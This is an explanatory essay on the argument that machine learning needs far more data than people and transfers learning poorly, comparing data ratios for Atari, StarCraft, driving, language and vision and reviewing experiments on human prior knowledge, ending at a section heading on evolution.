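# The argument that machine learning needs far more data than people do and transfers learning poorly

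## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Human-level artificial intelligence is software that could do the work people do, about as well and as cheaply as they do it. Researchers disagree by decades about when anyone will build it. Some of those who give late dates rest their case on the way current systems learn, which in their view compares badly with the way a child or a new employee learns. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

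1. Machines need far more data than people do to reach the same skill (the data claim).
2. What a system learns in one setting fails in a slightly different one (the transfer claim).
3. Current systems lack structured logical and causal reasoning (the reasoning claim).
4. Human-level AI requires these abilities, and more data, computing power and tuning of existing methods will not supply them. Several breakthroughs are therefore still to come.
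5. Breakthroughs are slow and nobody can schedule them, so human-level AI is probably far off.

Experiments can test the data, transfer and reasoning claims, because all three concern systems that already exist. Steps 4 and 5 concern what human-level AI requires and how fast research moves, which benchmarks can't settle. A reader can accept all three claims and still reject step 4. Robert Long and Asya Bergal describe two ways to reject such arguments in a footnote to AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a catalogue from about 2019. One can deny that human-level intelligence needs the capacity in question, or deny that current methods are unable to produce it.

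A breakthrough here means a new method, as opposed to a better-tuned or larger version of an old one. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra made much the same distinction in 2020, in a passage that Alexander (2026) reprints in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She distinguished steady refinement of network designs and learning algorithms from advances that make it feasible to train a sufficiently powerful system when doing so was practically impossible before.

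### How the systems learn

A neural network is a mesh of simple processing units, usually in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. What it computes depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training sets those numbers by correction. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives the example of a network that has to tell dogs from cats. It starts in a random state, engineers feed it a million labelled pictures, and each picture shifts the wiring a little towards the right answer. One step of this can be written

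$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the parameters, L(θ) for the error on the current examples, ∇L(θ) for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for a small step size. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out ∇L(θ), and "deep learning" is the name for training networks that have at least one layer between input and output.

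Large language models are trained in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word) over a very large body of writing, and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. Reinforcement learning often follows. The system acts and receives a reward, such as a game score or a passed software test, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, the system learns directly which actions lead to reward. Model-based systems also learn a world model, which predicts an action's results, and use it to plan.

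A trained language model can also learn a task from instructions or a few examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. This doesn't change the parameters θ, so what the model learned disappears with the input unless something outside the network stores it.

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. Much of the disagreement over the data claim is about whether to count the learner's earlier experience. A lawyer may master an unfamiliar kind of contract from three examples, after twenty years of reading other contracts. A language model may also need only three examples, after pretraining on more text than any lawyer could read.

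Transfer means using what was learned in one task to do another. The usual test is to give a system inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and measure how far its performance drops. Inputs can differ from the training data slightly or greatly, and people who argue about transfer often have different degrees in mind.

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Someone with long timelines expects it to take several decades, though what counts as long has shifted. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Cotra about the forecast she had made at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She was forecasting "transformative AI", software with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, which she defined as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. According to Karnofsky's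 summary, her report gave it a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Alexander now puts the range of the discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming from people who expect the current approach to prove fruitless. This is his impression of a debate among forecasters, not a poll. If he is right, a forecast of 2055 was in the middle of the range in 2021 but is a sceptic's forecast in 2026.

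### The argument from 2016 to 2026

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, cite a line of critics of neural networks that goes back to Minsky and Papert in 1969 and includes Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1988. Their article, published in a journal in 2017, is a good starting point because it applies the claims about data, transfer and reasoning to a single system.

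That system was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues presented in 2015. It learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. The network was model-free. It estimated Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on, and chose actions with high values. Mnih and colleagues trained it separately for each game, so it had to learn both a visual system and a way of playing from scratch each time.

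Lake and colleagues chose the game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature runs out. The DQN had almost 500 times as much practice as the professional gamer it was compared with, and it scored less than a tenth as well. Later variants of the network came close to the gamer's score, but only after a great deal of play. Lake and colleagues inferred from how the network works that changing the colour of the objects, or the goal, would ruin its performance unless someone retrained it. A person can take up a new goal at once. Their examples were getting the lowest possible score, touching every floe exactly once, and beating a friend by just enough not to embarrass them. They explained this flexibility by proposing that people build a causal model of the game, which represents what the objects are and what causes what, and can then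 use it for any purpose they like.

None of this is a forecast. Lake and colleagues said they wanted to build on the successes of neural networks, and they expected future networks to acquire causal reasoning and intuitive physics, either by design or by learning from related tasks. They also said their article had little bearing on AI that isn't designed to resemble human thought. A reader who concludes from their article that human-level AI is far off is adding steps 4 and 5, which the article doesn't include.

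Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whose critiques of 1998 and 2001 are also on AI Impacts' list, extended the case to deep learning as a whole in "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018). He was assessing deep learning as it stood at the start of that year, more than two years before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. In section headings that AI Impacts cites, he writes that deep learning "thus far" is data hungry, is shallow with a limited capacity for transfer, has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, and cannot inherently tell causation from correlation. He therefore makes the data and transfer claims almost word for word, along with the causal half of the reasoning claim. AI Impacts also credits him with a stronger claim about data, that training a system to human level would take more than anyone will be able to generate or acquire. This is stronger because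 a machine could need a thousand times more data than a person and there could still be enough on the internet to train it.

Long and Bergal warn that their catalogue includes any work that plausibly supports pessimism about current methods, whether or not its authors were pessimists. The longest forecast in it has little to do with data or transfer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected human-level AI to take "hundreds of years", and the passage they quote argues this by analogy with other sciences. For example, gravitational waves were detected ninety-nine years after Einstein predicted them.

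Cotra approached the argument as a forecaster. She told Filan that before her report people fell into two camps. One expected human-level AI any day, because a computer as powerful as the brain was becoming cheap. The other said something like "Deep learning can't take us all the way there" and expected it in perhaps seventy years. She named nobody in the second camp, and she thought both camps were overconfident given how little anyone knew.

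In her own work, which she circulated in 2020 with a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra takes the data claim seriously but draws a different conclusion from it. She thought that a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She also thought researchers were unlikely to design a learning algorithm by hand that could do this, since the standard one had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. But ordinary, inefficient training might produce a network that learns quickly, if the training tasks rewarded quick learning and went on for long enough. Researchers call this meta-learning. It would be hugely expensive, and Karnofsky gives a figure of around a million trillion dollars, at 2021 prices, for training a model larger than a human brain on tasks in which every attempt takes days or months of thought. Other people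 treated the shortcoming as a sign that a discovery was missing, but Cotra treated it in her forecast largely as a computing cost that falling prices and rising budgets would eventually cover.

Karnofsky, her colleague, said the objection he heard most often was that, without fundamentally new approaches, no amount of trial-and-error training would teach a machine everything a human learns. He thought the objection might be correct but said he would not bet on it.

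In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, Bouchard (2025) applied the argument to the large language models that OpenAI had released since 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI. Bouchard saw a moderate improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another from GPT-4 to o3-mini, held that AGI would require deep scientific discoveries, and found no evidence that they were close. Of everyone discussed here, Bouchard comes closest to asserting the whole argument, from its premises to a specific date. The judgement about the pace of progress is the part most likely to become outdated. Alexander, a year later, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, and reads them as showing that systems have gone well past tasks that take a person seconds and are approaching tasks that take a full day.

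The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel restated the data claim for the newest models in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026). He doubts that the sample efficiency of training has improved much in recent years and attributes most of the progress to more and better data. He considers even reinforcement learning a way of making data. A company uses computing power to generate many attempts at a problem, picks out the good ones with an automatic check, and trains the model to produce more like them. This works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so companies pay human experts for demonstrations, at least hundreds of them for each skill.

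As evidence, Patel points out that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that outsiders can copy data through a public interface but cannot copy training tricks, so data must be driving progress. This is suggestive at best, because methods also spread through publications and people who change jobs, which would shorten the lag too.

Patel does not go on to step 5. He notes that a company can recover the cost of wasteful training over billions of uses, and he leaves open whether AI systems without human-level sample efficiency could solve the remaining research problems. The closest he comes to a forecast is a bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

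### Disagreement over what is missing

Lake and colleagues want machines to have causal models of the world, especially the intuitive physics and intuitive psychology that infants show early in life. An infant expects a solid object to keep existing when it is out of sight, and a child who watches someone play a new game assumes that the figure on the screen has a goal. Such knowledge leaves less to learn. They also want compositionality (the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts) and learning-to-learn. They think a neural network could contain all of this, and they take no position on whether engineers build it in or the network acquires it.

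Marcus argues that the missing element is symbolic structure, meaning abstract rules like those of algebra or grammar, which hold for any value put into them. He called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Judea Pearl, whom AI Impacts lists with Marcus and Lake under causal models, bases his case on a mathematical limit to what can be learned from observation alone.

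Bouchard puts more weight on learning after deployment. People keep learning at work, while a language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. Bouchard adds that continual learning would be of little use to a system that learned thousands of times more slowly than people, so sample efficiency has to improve too. Bouchard also lists planning over nested goals and learning from video as unsolved problems. The case for video is close to a case for world models, since predicting what a car will do at a red light takes some understanding of cars and lights. Patel's complaint is about the inefficiency itself. He suspects that people are on a different curve, one that larger versions of present models will not reach.

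These diagnoses lead to different tests. If machine learning lacks causal models, a network that acquired one through ordinary training would be enough to meet the objection, without any new invention. It is harder to tell whether Marcus's demand has been met, because a language model that writes and runs a program could count either as the hybrid he asked for or as a neural network that learned to use a tool. No result from a model with frozen parameters can show whether a system could keep learning for months in a job.

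The word "several" in step 4 is shaky for the same reason. A list of five missing capacities might require five breakthroughs or only one. Long and Bergal note that the challenges in their catalogue may overlap, and that some may be special cases of others. In an example from Lake and colleagues, people who already know that objects are solid and persist learn new tasks faster, so a better model of the world would both reduce the data needed and help with transfer.

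### From single-task networks to pretrained models

The Frostbite network began with random parameters, trained on one game and pursued one fixed goal. Large pretrained models share none of these features, so the famous evidence has to be re-examined for each difference.

A pretrained model has already learned a great deal before it begins a new task. The claim that it needs more data than a person could therefore refer to either the total data it has been trained on or the additional data it needs to learn one more skill. These two amounts were nearly the same for the DQN. The total has grown enormously since 2016, while the additional data can be as little as a few examples in the input. Patel maintains, however, that even a pretrained model still needs far more data than an educated person to learn a new skill.

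Language models also don't have the fixed goal that the DQN had. The DQN could not try for the lowest possible score because it was trained to raise its score, but anyone can ask a language model to try for it. The model may still do this badly, but the cause would be something other than a goal fixed in training.

Transfer has become harder to test, which makes it harder for optimists to show that models do it well. With an Atari network, researchers knew exactly what the training data contained and could change a single detail of the game. A model trained on much of the written record may do well on a problem that looks new because its data included something very similar. Patel describes companies that deliberately add common office tasks to the training distribution. When a model then performs those tasks well, the result shows that its training covered them, but doesn't weaken the claim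 that models transfer learning poorly.

Many current systems are also agents, in which a model works in a loop with tools, runs code, looks things up and keeps notes in files. The reasoning claim can therefore be true of what the network can work out in one pass without being true of the agent. The notes also matter to Bouchard's point, because they let an agent retain information between sessions while its parameters stay fixed.

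The older experiments still have value, because training still works by making a long series of small corrections. Any of the DQN's troubles that came from this update rule may well persist in its successors, but pretraining may have removed those that came from starting without prior knowledge. The 2015 results cannot separate the two causes, because every network in them used this rule and started without prior knowledge.

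It is also unclear whether the change was itself a breakthrough. GPT-3, which could take on many tasks from a few examples in its input, appeared four years after Lake and colleagues called for machines that learn to learn. Someone who considers it a new method can argue that step 4 was right in 2016 and that one item on the list arrived quickly. But if it was the old method on a larger scale, then scale supplied an ability that had seemed to need a new idea. Alexander takes this second view of more recent progress. He sees no paradigm shift since Cotra's forecast, and he classes as a kink in the trend the technique of letting models compute for longer before they answer, which spread in 2024.

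## How much more data do machines use than people?

People who argue that machines need far more data than humans quote ratios from about 500 to about a million, though by one well-known estimate a child has taken in more data than the machine. The figures differ mostly because people make different choices about what to count.

### Words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour on average. At that rate, someone awake sixteen hours a day would take in 210 million words over about 105,000 waking hours by age eighteen. Patel gives the total as roughly 200 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, it would be closer to 280 million, but the difference is trivial compared with the size of a training set.

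Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour is a guess, though a sensible one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts conversational English at about 2.5 words a second, so a person would hear 2,000 words in thirteen minutes of continuous talk. Estimates for small children are lower. Knoche, in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that disputes much of the data claim, cites Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) for an estimate of a few million adult words a year up to the age of four, while Patel's rate gives almost 12 million. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, round the total to 100 million words by the age of thirteen.

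Knoche lists the training set sizes of several openly released models: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by 200 million gives ratios of roughly 75,000 to 200,000. Patel's ratio is "close to a million fold" because he estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He gives no source for that range, and a ratio of a million would require about 200 trillion tokens. Knoche, by contrast, understates the gap when he puts a twelve-year-old's 100 million words roughly four orders of magnitude below a frontier training set. By his essay's own figures, the difference is more than five orders of magnitude.

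No plausible change to the human figure would close this gap. Cotra gives average reading speed as about four words a second. A person who read at that speed through every waking hour from birth to eighteen would read 1.5 billion words, or two billion tokens, and Llama 3.1's training data would still be about 7,500 times as large.

The meaning of the gap is less clear, because the two learners end up with different skills. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can work in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, medicine and programming, which no eighteen-year-old can. The size of a training set also reflects how much text a company chose to use, which may be far more than the model needed for any one of those skills. Knoche points out that internet text is abundant, so adding more of it has usually been more worthwhile than finding ways to learn more from each page. OpenAI trained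 GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, around 1,500 times a person's total. The ratio has since grown by a factor of 50 to 130 for the open models, but nobody concludes that they have become worse learners by the same factor.

Models also learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining, and counts of training tokens usually leave this practice out. Patel notes that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times.

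### Games

Games remove one of the difficulties with language, because the person and the machine do the same task and are scored on the same scale. For Frostbite, the DQN trained on 200 million frames, which at sixty frames a second is about 924 hours, or 38 days. The professional gamer had about two hours, which gives the factor of almost 500. Lake and colleagues add that the network went back over each frame about eight more times, and that the gamer had probably played some of the 49 Atari games before.

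The ratio depends on whether one compares scores after equal practice or the practice needed to reach equal scores. After two hours of practice, an improved version of the network scored below 3.5% of the gamer's level, compared with about 1.5% for random play. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours, and ended at 83%. The original network never came near the gamer's score, so one cannot calculate how many times more practice it needed to match the gamer.

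People learned Frostbite in minutes. Two of the researchers watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. After about five minutes they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, against the gamer's average of 4,335, and within twenty minutes they had reached 7,810 and 6,710. Two researchers writing a paper about Frostbite are a poor sample, and these were single sessions, but the difference in the first few minutes is far too large for that to explain. The choice of game matters more, because Lake and colleagues picked one on which the DQN did badly. Frostbite therefore shows the gap near its widest.

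StarCraft II is a much harder game, in which players build up economies and armies in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The program first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which at about ten minutes a game is 18.5 years of play. This put the program above 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents (separately trained networks) then spent 44 days playing against each other and against saved earlier versions, and the three main agents finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

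Knoche works out the length of the second stage from details in the paper. For each agent, the training system processed about 50,000 steps a second, where a step is one decision and covers about 0.37 seconds of game time. The system used all its data twice, so Knoche counts only 25,000 of these steps as new:

$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369\ \text{s} \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11}\ \text{s} \approx 13{,}300\ \text{years}$$

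If all 50,000 steps were new, the total would double to about 26,700 years.

DeepMind's earlier announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that each agent in the first version had up to 200 years of play while training for 14 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. Agents in the later version each trained for 44 days on 32 chips. If the amount of play rises in proportion to chips and days, each of them had up to 1,260 years of play, or about 15,000 for all twelve, which is close to Knoche's result.

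Cotra's figure for AlphaStar is 400,000 subjective years, thirty times Knoche's. Part of the difference may lie in the unit. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second, so it need not match a second on the game's clock. But the unit can't easily account for the whole difference, because even if every decision counts as a full subjective second, including the repeats, DeepMind's training speeds give only about 72,000 years. Multiplying 200 years by the almost 900 players created in the later training run gives 180,000, but those players were frozen copies of the twelve agents, so this would count the same training many times. Without a derivation for the 400,000, Knoche's figure is the one to use, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two.

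The 13,300 years is the total for twelve agents, and a single agent had about 1,100 years. The smaller figure is the right one to compare with one person's practice, because a human player's total doesn't include their opponents' practice. Knoche says that a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play, which would mean the agent had more than 1,000 times as much practice, although "competitive" is a lower standard than the top league.

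### Driving

Patel says a teenager learns to drive a car with about twenty hours of practice, and Knoche says a few dozen. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, twenty hours is 600 miles. By Knoche's figures for 2026, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles while supervising the company's driver-assistance system as it steered. Those totals are about 330,000 times and 17 million times the learner's 600 miles.

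Patel says the teenager has had three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed, even counting all sixteen years of moving about in the physical world. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At the same 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles come to 333 million hours, which is 3,600 times as much and fits Patel's range. Waymo's miles come to 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as much. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting three billion of them would raise the ratio to about a thousand.

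All these driving figures record how far the cars have gone, rather than how much driving the systems needed in order to learn. Much of the distance came after the systems could already drive, and a company has little reason to train on every uneventful mile of motorway. The counts also include driving done after the software reached the standard of a newly qualified driver, since neither company was aiming for that standard. The figures are better read as upper limits on the real driving used in training than as measurements of it.

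Patel makes a similar comparison for robots. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still don't have robots that can do complex, open-ended work. But the tasks differ, because the human operator already knows how to see a cup and pick it up and only has to learn the controls, while the robot's network has to learn all of this.

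### The senses

A child hears words while also seeing, touching and moving, and a count of words leaves all of that out. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning and a critic of language models, tried to put a number on vision in slides for a talk at Harvard in 2024, which Knoche reproduces. He took two million optic nerve fibres for both eyes, ten bytes a second for each fibre, and 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life:

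$$2 \times 10^{6} \times 10\ \text{bytes/s} \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

For the language model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these assumptions, a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model, and a twelve-year-old about 170 times as much.

Knoche thinks LeCun's rate per fibre is eight times too high. The essay relies on Koch and colleagues (2006), who measured the signals that cells in guinea-pig retinas send towards the brain and estimated that a human retina transmits around 10 million bits a second through about a million fibres. This is ten bits a second for each fibre, where LeCun had ten bytes. Knoche also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, since the two eyes see mostly the same scene, and allows 200 million waking seconds up to the age of twelve:

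$$10^{6} \times 10\ \text{bits/s} \times 1.2 \times 2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s} = 2.4 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

For the text, Knoche takes the largest of the open training sets, 40 trillion tokens, and counts information instead of storage space. A token is about four characters long, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A token therefore carries about four bits, and the whole set 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure the child has had 15 times as much data as the model, even though the model has had over 100,000 times as many words. Counting the text at its storage size, 16 bits a token, reduces the child's lead to a factor of about 4.

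But Patel also includes the senses, and he estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood, still far fewer than the machine. Knoche's total for vision would be 600 trillion tokens, at four bits per token. Their estimates differ by a factor of thousands because they convert what people see into tokens at different rates. A hundred billion tokens over eighteen years is about 260 per waking second, while Knoche's bit rate is equivalent to 3 million tokens per second.

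Neither rate is clearly correct. The optic nerve carries millions of bits a second while a child stares at the same kitchen wall, and hardly any of them teach the child anything new. Knoche acknowledges that the estimate doesn't allow for this repetition. But too low a rate leaves out detail that the child may use. Whether machines or people use more data therefore depends on how much of what people see is useful for learning, and that can't be worked out from the capacity of the optic nerve.

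### Blind and deafblind people

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects much better learning algorithms than today's, raised another difficulty in the comments on Knoche's essay. Byrnes wrote that people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If visual data explained how people learn so much from so few words, blind people should learn much less. Patel makes the same reply, though neither cites a study.

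Estimates differ on how much input such a person loses. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Applied to Knoche's total, those shares would give a blind twelve-year-old at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, a seventh of the text in the largest open training set, and a deafblind child at most about a thirteenth. The model would then again have received more data than the child. Knoche, however, guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the visual figure. If so, a blind child still receives about as many bits as Knoche credited to sight alone, which is about 15 times as many as the model.

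The reply counts against explaining human learning by the sheer volume of visual data, because people can evidently lack most of that data without much harm to their general intelligence. Experience outside language may still be important, since a deafblind child handles objects, moves around, acts on people and finds out what happens next. Nobody has grown up on text alone, so there is no human case to compare with a model trained only on text.

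Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words and still reach full general intelligence. But signing is language too, and a child whose family signs fluently may take in as much as a hearing child does.

Byrnes also notes that current frontier models have trained on images as well as text. A comparison that includes what a child sees should include those images, but Knoche's total for the machine includes only text.

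### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison would require both learners to reach the same skill and would count earlier experience for both or neither. Most of the famous ratios count only the person's practice at the task but all of the machine's experience, because the machine has never done anything else. The table adds the person's earlier life, counting sixteen waking hours a day up to age 16 for the driver and 20 for the game players. It converts the mileages above to hours at 30 miles an hour and counts one AlphaStar agent instead of twelve.

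| Task | Machine's experience | Ratio to the person's practice | Ratio to the person's whole waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite (DQN, 2015) | 924 hours | about 460 | about 0.008 |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar, 2019) | about 1,100 years | over 1,000 | about 80 |
| Driving (Waymo, real miles) | 6.7 million hours | about 330,000 | about 70 |
| Driving (Tesla, real miles) | 333 million hours | about 17 million | about 3,600 |

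Frostbite, the best-known example, no longer shows that machines need more data once the gamer's earlier experience is counted, because the gamer had over a hundred times as much experience of the world as the network did. Before publication, a reviewer of the article by Lake and colleagues objected that the two were solving different tasks, since the network was starting from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed. They answered that people never start from scratch, and that a machine meant to learn like a person should also come to a new task with a long history of experience. That is a reasonable research programme, but accepting the objection means giving up the claim that the factor of 500 measures a difference in learning ability.

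The AlphaStar comparison is the best of these because the system's skill is known on the human scale. It played on the same online ladder as people, with speed limits that a professional player had approved. One agent still had about 80 times as much experience as a twenty-year-old has had of anything at all. The gap in StarCraft experience is even larger, because all of the agent's hours were spent on the game and hardly any of the person's were. However, AlphaStar's method dates from 2019, and later systems learned some games from far less play. The driving ratios concern current systems, but it is unclear how many of the miles were used for training.

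For language, the clearest comparison is between the number of words a model is trained on and the number a child hears, but it is flawed because the model learns a different and much broader set of skills. Training a model on only as many words as a child hears would be a more direct test. For vision, there is no agreement yet on what unit to count.

Byrnes says that to fully match people at learning to drive, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get thirty hours in a real car. He is confident that no existing algorithm could learn this way, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did, and someone would have done it by now. Knoche accepts that some ideas are missing but doubts that this approach would be easier, partly because the resulting network might be too big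 for a car's computer. Knoche gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is about 900 times a teenager's twenty hours and less than a three-hundredth of what Waymo's cars have done.

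## Why do people need less data?

People might need less data because they start with more knowledge, because evolution gave them a better way of learning, or because their brains are bigger than any artificial network. Researchers have tested the effect of prior knowledge experimentally, but the claims about evolution and brain size rest mostly on arithmetic, which still rules out some possibilities.

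### Prior knowledge

Learning theory has a formula for what prior knowledge is worth. Suppose a learner has to find the correct rule in a list of |H| candidates. It sees random examples with their right answers, strikes out every candidate that gets one wrong, and settles on any survivor. A bad candidate, one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, survives m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure the learner will accept, and solving for m gives

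$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05, so the learned rule must be right at least 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of ending up with a worse one. With 2^1000 candidate rules, the learner needs about 13,900 examples. With 2^10, it needs about 200, although it learns in the same way. Halving the number of candidates reduces the number of examples needed by about 14.

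The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner who can choose informative examples may need far fewer. The formula also works only if the correct rule is on the list. A learner need not discard any candidates, and can instead treat some as more probable than others. If it gives the correct rule a prior probability p, then ln(1/p) replaces ln|H| in the formula. Knoche similarly argues that learning from few examples depends largely on the representations a learner starts with, and much less on its learning algorithm.

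Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested the role of prior knowledge by making it harder for people to use. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They then redrew it to hide particular cues, keeping the layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version without being told the goal.

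| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces can bear the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for danger | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
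| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual cues about objects at all | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped. When the objects were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, while nearly everyone did in the original game. But players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys slowed players much less, raising the average time to about three minutes. The 20-minute figure for the hardest version may be too low, because many players gave up before finishing and the researchers had to more than double the pay to keep people going.

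The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect the agent, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the practice it needed. They attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a prior of its own because it processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

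The smaller game also allows a direct comparison with people. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed about 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were and how to use them. The agent took about 4 million in both versions, so removing the cues reduced people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. In the larger game, losing all the visual cues slowed people elevenfold, but that game was too hard for any agent of the time, so there is no ratio to compare. The players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. When the researchers also scrambled the keys and reversed gravity, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it leaves most of the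 gap in the smaller game unexplained.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another simple game, thirty people went straight to a princess, who looked like the goal, and missed rewards hidden in empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. In terms of the formula, the players had nearly excluded the correct rule from the possibilities they considered.

The opposite experiment is to give a machine the knowledge that people have. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA, which assumes that every game contains objects of a few kinds, which may move by themselves or chase other objects. It also assumes that something happens only when two objects touch, that the outcome is one of 14 types, such as destroying or teleporting one of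 them, and that a game ends when the number of some object reaches zero. EMPA scores possible games of this form by how well each explains what has happened on the screen. It makes unfamiliar kinds of objects touch to see what they do, and it plans its moves by simulating the most probable game.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Twenty people played each game, and both people and programs saw the objects as plain coloured blocks. The measure of efficiency combined the share of levels completed with the number completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. An improved version of the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a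 path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the improved DQN needed 250,000 steps to solve two and had not solved the others after a million.

Even with these assumptions and only ten kinds of object, EMPA had to choose among more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, or about 2^125. At ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,800 random examples for that many possibilities. EMPA could learn from fewer because it chose actions that would give it new information.

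The comparison favors EMPA in two ways. EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to detect them visually. It also described possible games using part of the language the test games were written in, so the correct game was nearly always among those it could describe. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well.

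In the comments on Knoche's essay, one reader objected that EMPA isn't deep learning, so it isn't evidence of deep learning's inefficiency. Another replied that EMPA shows an ordinary learning method can keep up with people once it has informative assumptions, so people's speed need not come from a better algorithm. The reply is right but incomplete, because EMPA also relied on how it explored and planned. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed on many more games, about as often as the network did. People's advantage in such games seems to come from knowing what kinds of things to expect and using that knowledge to decide what to try.

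### Evolution and the size of the genome

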